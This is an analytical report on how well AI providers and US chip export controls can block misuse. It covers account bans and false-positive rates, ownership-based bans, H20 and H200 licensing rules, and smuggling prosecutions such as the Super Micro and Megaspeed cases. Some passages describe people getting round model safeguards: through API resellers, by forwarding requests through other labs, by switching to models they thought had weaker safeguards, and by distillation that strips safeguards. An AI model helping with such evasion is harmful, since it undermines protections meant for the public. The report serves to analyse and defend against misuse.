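Hackers also use resellers. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC says attackers run this software on cheap open models or through illegal API resellers. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*,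 adds that the increase spans several sectors. The agency does not say in its statement how many attackers use each route, which matters because providers can act against resellers but can do almost nothing about open models.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

A provider could catch more misuse by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also block more innocent customers. Because malicious users are rare, even a good detector can block many innocent customers.

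Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to people planning serious harm. Its detector flags 95 per cent of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 95 accounts correctly and about 5,000 of the other 999,900 by mistake. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to people planning serious harm, so suspending them all would affect more than 50 innocent customers for each guilty one.

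Half the flagged accounts would be guilty only if the detector flagged no more than about 95 innocent accounts, or one in 10,500. It would have to flag innocent accounts at less than a fiftieth of its current rate without missing any more guilty ones.

The provider could have a person review each flag. Suppose the reviewers judge 19 cases in 20 correctly, whether the account is guilty or innocent. They would uphold the flags on about 90 guilty accounts and about 250 innocent ones. Only about a quarter of the suspended accounts would be guilty, though that is far better than without review. At ten minutes a case, the reviews would take about 850 hours.

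The results change if misuse is common. The table shows results for the same detector, without the reviewers, when one account in 100 is malicious.

| | 100 malicious accounts in a million | 10,000 malicious accounts in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty accounts flagged | 95 | 9,500 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | About 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are guilty | 1.9 per cent | 66 per cent |

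Mass registration of fake accounts is closer to the right-hand column. Fake accounts also tend to resemble one another, so the provider has more evidence than it would from a single suspicious request. A lone attacker with one account belongs in the left-hand column, and a provider that wants to avoid hurting honest users has good reason to respond to a first flag with a milder measure than a ban.

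### Bans, appeals and reinstatements

The real figures are less complete than those in the example. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or 10.6 per cent of the appeals and about 0.4 per cent of the bans.

Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months, so the number rose almost eightfold. In the first half of 2025 it had banned 690,000, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). For comparison, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024. About 3 per cent of banned users appealed in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 4 per cent to more than 10 per cent. This could mean that Anthropic has become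 less careful about whom it bans or more willing to admit mistakes.

The error rate for 2026 is probably between the two percentages. The 0.4 per cent is probably too low, since many innocent people will not bother to appeal. It also counts fake accounts, which make Anthropic's bans look more accurate than they are for real people, because a reseller that loses 20,000 accounts has little reason to appeal for any of them. The 10.6 per cent is probably too high as an estimate for all bans, because people who know they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. If 10.6 per cent of all bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months.

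The totals also mix very different offences. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists both repeated breaches of the usage policy and signing up from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. Someone in Shanghai who used Claude to practise English could be in the same total as the espionage operator. Without a breakdown by offence, or the number of honest accounts, outsiders cannot work out how often the company bans innocent people.

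### What an identity check can establish

A provider can reduce both errors by finding out more about its customers, though each kind of check gives fairly narrow information. An identity document shows that a person of that name exists, and a live photograph can show that the person was there when the account was opened. A payment method shows that someone can pay and often where the bank is. A company register shows who legally owns the firm, if the entry is honest and up to date.

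None of this establishes who reads the answer. An employee can pass it to a friend or sell it. Even the reader may not know where it came from, because Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as though their own models had written them. One customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese army and was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Another was handling data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry. Neither customer needed to deceive Anthropic, and an identity check on the account holder would have revealed nothing about them.

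The forwarding also exposed Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers, because it sent their confidential data to an American company. Anthropic could see what those customers were working on, and in some cases who they were, only by looking at the content of the requests.

Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive. A reseller that needs 5,000 accounts must find 5,000 convincing identities, and more whenever the provider closes some of the accounts. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans those that fail the check.

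Checking only suspicious accounts is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem. In the example above, the provider would ask roughly 5,100 account holders for identification and leave the other 995,000 alone. If nine in ten of the innocent people asked complied, about 500 of them would lose their accounts instead of 5,000. Some of the guilty would also pass, since a person planning harm may have a genuine passport.

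### Restriction by ownership

Anthropic had long kept Claude out of China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News). In September 2025 it extended the ban to firms majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. A check on location alone would let a Chinese laboratory buy access through a Singapore subsidiary, but the ownership rule bars the subsidiary too.

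The rule is simple but crude. A freight company in Rotterdam that uses Claude to translate invoices would lose access if a Chinese parent held 51 per cent of it but keep access if the parent held 49 per cent, although the parent may have much the same influence in both cases. Ownership can also run through several companies. A parent that owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a subsidiary, can usually control the subsidiary, but its share of it is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). Whoever applies the rule has to decide whether to use the 60 per cent held at each level or the combined 36 per cent.

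Whether the Rotterdam company counts as wrongly blocked depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to stop dangerous requests, it does, because its invoices are harmless. But Anthropic says it withholds Claude from Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries for national security reasons, and fears that the Chinese government could use the technology for military or surveillance work. By that standard, the company is one of the intended targets.

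There is some evidence on how often a regional ban catches harmless work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served military ends. The ban is meant to stop users like the toxin researchers, and it succeeded where the biology classifier failed, by giving Anthropic a reason to close their accounts without having to prove they meant harm.

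The rule works best against companies that are open about their owners. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company with no visible connection to itself. The shell company resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and apparently collected the conversations for training. A register entry for the shell company would not have helped much. The seven laboratories in the September report are all based in China, so the older location-based ban already covered them. Their success in getting around it shows that Anthropic often could not recognise a barred company, and lowering the ownership threshold from 50 per cent to 25 would not have changed that. The ban still made them use resellers and hide their activity, which costs money and risks losing the accounts partway through a project.

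### Moving to an open-weight model

A blocked user who can't find a reseller can turn to an open-weight model. If that model does the job equally well, the block achieves very little, yet it still harms honest customers who lost access by mistake.

This argument matters only as far as open models match hosted ones. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and trail the best hosted models by some months. The gap is small enough that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all had models in the top 15 on a leaderboard run by the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis in February, according to TechInformed. All three publish the weights of many of their models. But a provider can't tell from a model's rank on a general leaderboard whether the model can do the particular thing the provider wants to prevent.

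Open models seem to be good enough for ordinary break-ins. Martin reports that the NCSC calls them capable and cheap, and says the weaknesses attackers are exploiting are not new. The NCSC also thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Blocking the account of someone attempting an ordinary break-in may slow the attack for a day or two while they set up another model.

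The laboratories' own behaviour suggests that a gap remains at the frontier. Moonshot and DeepSeek had their own models and still sent customers' requests to Claude, although they also wanted the answers as training data. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. The effectiveness of one provider's strict controls therefore depends on the safeguards of other hosted models as well as on the state of open models.

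Where only the best hosted models can do something dangerous, a block delays misuse by roughly as long as open models take to catch up. A delay of a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders with vetted access can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. The same delay is less valuable in biology, where a vaccine or treatment may take years and a dangerous design remains dangerous in the meantime.

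Distillation can shorten that period. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can help users achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities, even when the answers contained little about either subject. The frontier model's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. A provider could therefore refuse every request for an exploit but miss a distillation campaign that asked only for ordinary programming help, and some of its model's hacking ability could end up in an open-weight model that the provider cannot switch off.

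## How finely can a chip embargo be aimed?

A chip's seller normally can't see how the buyer uses it, so an export control has to rely on what officials and exporters can find out before the chip ships. The US rules depend on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, who is buying it and what the buyer will use it for. BIS can tighten or loosen each of these criteria separately.

### The chip, the country, the buyer and the use

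Whether a chip needs an export licence usually depends most on its performance. Chips above certain thresholds need a licence for China and many other destinations. Exporters can generally sell chips below those thresholds freely, except to buyers and for uses that BIS restricts anyway.

BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. The chip controls apply to groups D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns), D:4 (countries that raise missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under US arms embargoes, including China). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that countries also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of US partners, are exempt.

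BIS can restrict a buyer by name or by its parent company. The BIS Entity List names companies that need a licence for US goods, but someone first has to identify them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes several firms in the network around the Chinese technology company Huawei that operated with few or no restrictions because they appeared independent. In 2024, BIS added 140 companies to the list, including some of these firms. A rule based on the parent company covers new subsidiaries without anyone having to name them, provided the exporter can find out who owns them.

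Use is the hardest of the four to check. CSIS gives the example of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. US rules restricted its factory for advanced chips but not its factory for older types. A bridge with an automated overhead track carried silicon wafers between the two, so they worked as a single factory. In 2024 BIS told exporters to check for such connections.

BIS can also punish a use after the fact. In May 2025 it warned foreign companies against training AI models on behalf of Chinese firms if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, BIS may put such a company on the Entity List even if nobody broke an export rule.

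### How officials measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The H100 performs only about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but 989 × 16 also comes to about 15,800. A manufacturer therefore can't get a lower score by quoting the slower 16-bit speed.

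The table applies the formula to the makers' published specifications. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The last column shows which chips fall under the performance limits that BIS set in January 2026 for sales to China.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under the 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
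| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

TPP doesn't measure memory, so the H100 and H200 have the same score although the H200 is the better chip. If memory can't deliver data quickly enough, much of the processor's speed is wasted. CSIS compares the processor to a fast assembly-line worker who has to wait for parts.

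### Chips built to fit under the line

The first controls, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The second condition mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share their results.

Nvidia responded by slowing the connections but keeping the processors fast. According to CSIS, the A800 exchanged data at 400 GB/s and the H800 at 300 GB/s. Nvidia could legally sell them to China because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds.

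CSIS identifies two mistakes in the design of the 2022 controls. Officials underestimated how far a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which is inefficient but works. They also relied too much on connection speed, which a manufacturer could understate or let customers adjust after the sale.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under control. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A lower TPP threshold of 1,600 applies only to chips that also meet the density test, though CSIS summarises the change as lowering the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600.

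Without the density test, a manufacturer could divide an H100 into four chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960. That is below the 4,800 threshold, so a customer could buy four of them. But the H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19, and each quarter would have the same density. The 2023 rule's strictest category includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all four would fall into it.

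Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia about designing chips around a threshold: "I'm going to control it the very next day." But BIS had taken a year to restrict the A800 and H800, which Chinese companies could lawfully buy in the meantime. Manufacturers can use a published threshold to work out exactly what they may sell, and therefore what to build. BIS could keep its criteria vague, but then an honest exporter wouldn't know whether a sale was legal.

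The 2023 revision also extended the controls to 43 more countries to stop chips from reaching China through them, and introduced the rule on parent companies. In 2024 BIS banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (the fast, stacked memory that AI chips use) from the HBM2E generation onwards.

### The country tiers of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies had the easiest access to chips, and arms-embargoed countries such as China remained largely shut out. Most of the world fell in between, with a limit on how many chips each country could import.

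The limit for most of these middle-tier countries was 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A buyer who wanted at most 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, could use a simpler procedure that did not count towards the national limit. The rule was therefore aimed mainly at large data centres and would have made little difference to a university with a few racks of chips.

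The tiers were meant to stop barred buyers from ordering through other countries, but they restricted many countries to reach a few buyers. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes broad chip bans, objected in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that about 120 countries faced a cap, including Israel, India and Singapore.

BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, one reason BIS gave was the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had "downgraded" to the second tier. The older controls on China stayed in force.

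### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The 2023 rules also had a less strict category, which started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of that density, so the H20 was 32 points below that threshold.

ITIF calls the H20 comparable to the H100, while *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that it is six times less powerful than the H200. The two descriptions reflect different parts of the chip. The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's calculating speed but more memory bandwidth. Training a large model depends heavily on calculating speed, whereas memory bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can write an answer. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, a strength that its low TPP did not reflect.

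In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, but did not change the published thresholds. Nvidia reported a cost of $5.5 billion for H20 stock and parts it had ordered. Few customers outside China wanted the chip because they could buy faster ones.

By July the policy had changed again. Wccftech reported that Nvidia had applied to resume sales and said officials had assured it of licences. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, objected that the H20 had helped companies such as DeepSeek rise.

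The government needed about three months to reverse the ban, but lifting it could not restore buyers' confidence in the supply. Suppose a Chinese cloud company can choose between an Nvidia chip that will earn it $120 and a Chinese chip at the same price that will earn it $100. The company sees a one in four chance that Washington will cut off spare parts and further supplies, forcing it to move its software to other hardware at a cost of $50 per Nvidia chip. The Nvidia chip would still earn $107.50 on average, so the company buys it. After a sudden ban and an equally sudden reversal, the company might raise its estimate to one in two. The Nvidia chip would then earn $95 on average, and the company buys the Chinese one even though the ban is over.

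ITIF argues that changes like these punish American companies for following the rules and push customers towards Chinese suppliers. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of China's own policy, which would have led some of these customers to leave Nvidia anyway. Tang and Tran report that Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips, in some cases by approving imports only if buyers also bought Chinese chips, reportedly at a ratio of 70 to 30.

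### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the details in January in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence. Officials previously presumed they would refuse applications, but now they decide each one on its merits if the chip and the buyer meet the conditions.

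The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and it must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. AMD's MI325X is under the TPP limit by less than half a per cent, which suggests that BIS chose the limits to fit particular products.

Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what US customers have received, measured in total processing performance (TPP) from the product's launch to the date of the application. If US customers had received two million H200s, China could receive one million. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the cap would allow just under a million, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The cap also removes the advantage of designing a chip only for China, because a chip with no US sales could not be exported there. However, it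 limits total exports, not each buyer's share, so a single company could in principle buy the full amount.

An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there before export. It can test a sample from each batch. This confirms that the chips are as fast as the exporter claims, but a laboratory test can't show who will use them. For that, the exporter has to supply several kinds of information and assurance:

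- It must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that barred parties will not get remote access to them.
- It must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and how it secures the building.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there.
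- Such a buyer may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity needed for them. This condition protects American supply and has nothing to do with whether the Chinese buyer is dangerous.

Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States. So the chips have to pass through the US first, where the government charges a 25 per cent tariff. ArentFox Schiff suggests that this arrangement may be a way to collect Trump's share without breaking a law against charging for export licences.

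Much depends on how officials apply the conditions, which look strict as written. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Commerce Department says the rule added significant national security requirements for anyone who wants a case-by-case review.

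From December 2025 to May 2026, exporters applied to send more than 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). But in July Kessler told Congress that China and Hong Kong had so far received only a "very small quantity", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

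Sales then picked up before stopping again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November the company said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. By then Beijing had restricted imports, which Washington can't undo by lifting its own ban. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

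### Chinese companies outside China

Like Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, the chip controls depend on ownership as well as location. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the company operates.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the same section of the regulations as its worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

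On 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had remained in force throughout. In June, BIS added that the requirement also covers servers and other products that contain the chips. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the guidance came just after the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had not given the legally required notice of its non-enforcement policy.

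The guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had, until further notice. BIS did not define "bona fide". For new sales, Crowell & Moring, another law firm, advises exporters to trace each customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent company. The freight company in Rotterdam with a Chinese parent would therefore need a licence for a server full of H200s, even if it would use the server only to plan delivery routes.

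A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary would find it harder to get a licence than its parent would. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review only to buyers located in China and Macau, and kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Officials can consider a Shanghai company's application for H200s on its merits, but they start from a presumption against its Dutch subsidiary. The stricter treatment makes some sense as a way to stop chips being diverted through third countries, but less if the concern is what the parent company might do with them.

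### The hospital and the weapons laboratory

Even with these adjustments, a hospital and a weapons laboratory can use identical chips. A performance threshold separates chips only by capability, so officials also have to tell the two buyers apart.

Conditions on buyers and uses are supposed to let a chip embargo be aimed precisely. Tang and Tran consider these conditions very hard to enforce inside China, where a buyer can move chips after import or hide its owners behind a shell company. They add that China's policy of combining military and civilian research makes the two harder to tell apart. For example, a hospital might share its computing centre with a university that also does work for the army.

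Supporters of chip controls can reply that the size of an order reveals something about its purpose. Suppose that training a leading model takes 10²⁶ operations and that each H100 completes 400 trillion useful operations a second. The time needed depends on the number of chips:

| H100s | Time to train the model |
|---|---|
| 64 | About 124 years |
| 1,000 | About 8 years |
| 25,000 | About 4 months |

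A hospital with 64 chips is clearly not training a leading model, so officials could let small orders through and concentrate on large ones, as the AI Diffusion Rule did with its simpler procedure for small buyers. The November 2026 rule applies the same idea to rented computing power, with a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Tang and Tran report that experts they consulted thought such thresholds could stay narrow, because ordinary research needs far less computing power than frontier training.

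Buyers can get around a quantity limit by splitting their orders or their work. If a developer can divide a job among ten clusters, officials have to set the limit about ten times lower to catch it, for example at 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, which affects many more ordinary users. Officials or cloud companies can instead try to work out which clusters belong together, much as a model provider links accounts, but they need more information about everybody's use to do that.

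The size of an order also indicates how much a buyer could do with the chips, but not how it will use them. The weapons laboratory might need only 64 chips, in which case its order would look just like the hospital's. An internet company may need tens of thousands of chips to run a public chatbot, and could use the same chips to train a model for the army.

The licences approved in early 2026 included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the approvals called into question whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the applications.

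The approvals did not necessarily breach the January rule, which excludes companies on the Entity List and those that meet the Commerce Department's own definition of a military user. The Pentagon's list is separate. But the two departments had classified these four companies differently, and a buyer can't be both an acceptable civilian customer and a military company to be kept away from advanced chips.

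Who counts as wrongly blocked depends on the embargo's aim, as with Anthropic's ownership rule. Tang and Tran say the US government has not settled on one. If it wants to limit China's total computing power, even the hospital's 64 chips add to that total, and the 50 per cent cap is a more relevant control than any check on the buyer.

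## How many chips get past the embargo, and what has it achieved?

Limits on who can buy chips and how many they can buy help only if the chips go where the exporter says they will, and many do not. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the latest careful estimate. The embargo can still slow Chinese developers if smuggling replaces only some of the chips they would otherwise have bought, but this slowdown is harder to measure than the smuggling.

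### Why chips look easy to police

Chips look easier to police than software or models because few companies make the best ones, and inspectors can follow serial numbers and visit data centres. But chips become harder to track after the first sale. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a reseller, a broker and a cloud company before anybody switches it on, and each seller may know only the next company in the chain. US officials can do very little once the chips reach China, where selling them is not illegal, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI.

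### How smugglers pass the checks

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two main routes for smuggling chips into China. In the first, a shell company outside China buys modest quantities from resellers and ships them there. In the second, smugglers set up a genuine cloud company in a third country, order large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip companies, and send some of them to China. The second route is harder to spot because a working data centre gives the company a good reason to order chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) adds that Chinese sellers described simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

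According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, US prosecutors describe similar methods. In Tampa, they say the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a deal. In Los Angeles, shippers declared Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and the paperwork looked valid because chips going there did not then need a licence. In Houston, prosecutors allege that a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods as SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist.

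Some chips may get past the embargo through buyers in the United States. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Delivering a chip within the United States is not an export, so BIS receives no licence application to review for the first sale.

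### The largest prosecutions

The largest US case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that is not a defendant. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged company co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwanese broker Willy Sun and Steven Chang, the former general manager of the company's Taiwanese business. Prosecutors allege that the three schemed to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company that posed as the real customer.

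Prosecutors say this company had no room to store or use most of what it ordered. They explicitly state that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI reads other passages of the indictment as implying that at least half the total did.

The alleged methods were meant to defeat physical counts and serial-number checks, which make chips look easy to police. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection. According to prosecutors, the inspectors had seen non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. Prosecutors also cite a December 2025 recording, made the day before a Commerce Department inspection, in which Sun and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers.

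Sun admitted four counts in a plea agreement he signed in November 2026, which requires him to help prosecutors if they ask. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Super Micro has said that it is cooperating with the investigation and that the defendants' actions broke its policies, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

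The other US cases are much smaller. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s in a case against the company Hao Global (based on a plea deal), about 1,600 chips in a case involving ALX Solutions, and 400 older A100s in the Janford case. Together these come to less than a twentieth of the roughly 80,000 chips Epoch estimates for the Super Micro case. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in the five prosecutions it covers, and reports guilty pleas, some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

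Other governments have brought cases. Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, may be an example of CNAS's second route, though it says its business is lawful. A Bloomberg investigation, which Epoch AI quotes, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since it started in 2023. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but the difference alone does not prove it, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

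The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over as lead investigator.

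Nvidia remained free to supply Megaspeed for months after officials became suspicious. BIS could have put the company on the Entity List or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Nvidia says that BIS did neither and that its own block on Megaspeed was voluntary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

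Accounts of the investigation differ. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed that claim from a New York Times report. Eight days later the two departments issued their joint statement, partly to correct what they called inaccurate information in the press, but they did not mention a halt.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a closed-door interview to two House committees on 1 December 2026. He said in a prepared statement that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. That committee's Republicans said Huang could not tell them how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how it had vetted the company.

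A week later prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case, though the company is not a defendant. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, alongside Liaw and Chang. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide orders for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Shao is also at large.

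Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, according to Inquisitr. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. If so, the hold failed the way a block on an AI account can fail, because the buyer could return under another name.

### The Bureau's staff and budget

BIS's fiscal 2026 budget is $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). That is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, and it also has to pay for licensing and for work on every other kind of controlled technology. BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

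Enforcement spending was even lower when large-scale chip smuggling began. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) puts spending on defence-related export enforcement at $54.7 million in 2024 and proposes $158.1 million for 2026. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit in just three reported cases. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million from BIS, 10.5 per cent of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

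The administration now wants a much larger BIS. The agency requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

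Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Fines have risen, and the joint statement on Megaspeed claims an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration across all export cases. But CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that the government has also cut back on training and advice for exporters, which makes honest mistakes more likely.

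Fines can deter smugglers only if someone can collect them. Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $50 million and can sell them in China for $100 million, with a one in four chance that officials seize the shipment first. The smuggler makes $25 million on average. Adding a $200 million fine to each seizure would turn that into an average loss of $25 million. But a smuggler beyond the reach of US courts can ignore the fine, and two of the three people charged in the December indictment are fugitives.

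### Estimates of the smuggled total

CNAS made the first detailed estimate in June 2025. Its researchers found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. They also collected press reports, including one of a single $120 million order for 2,400 H100s.

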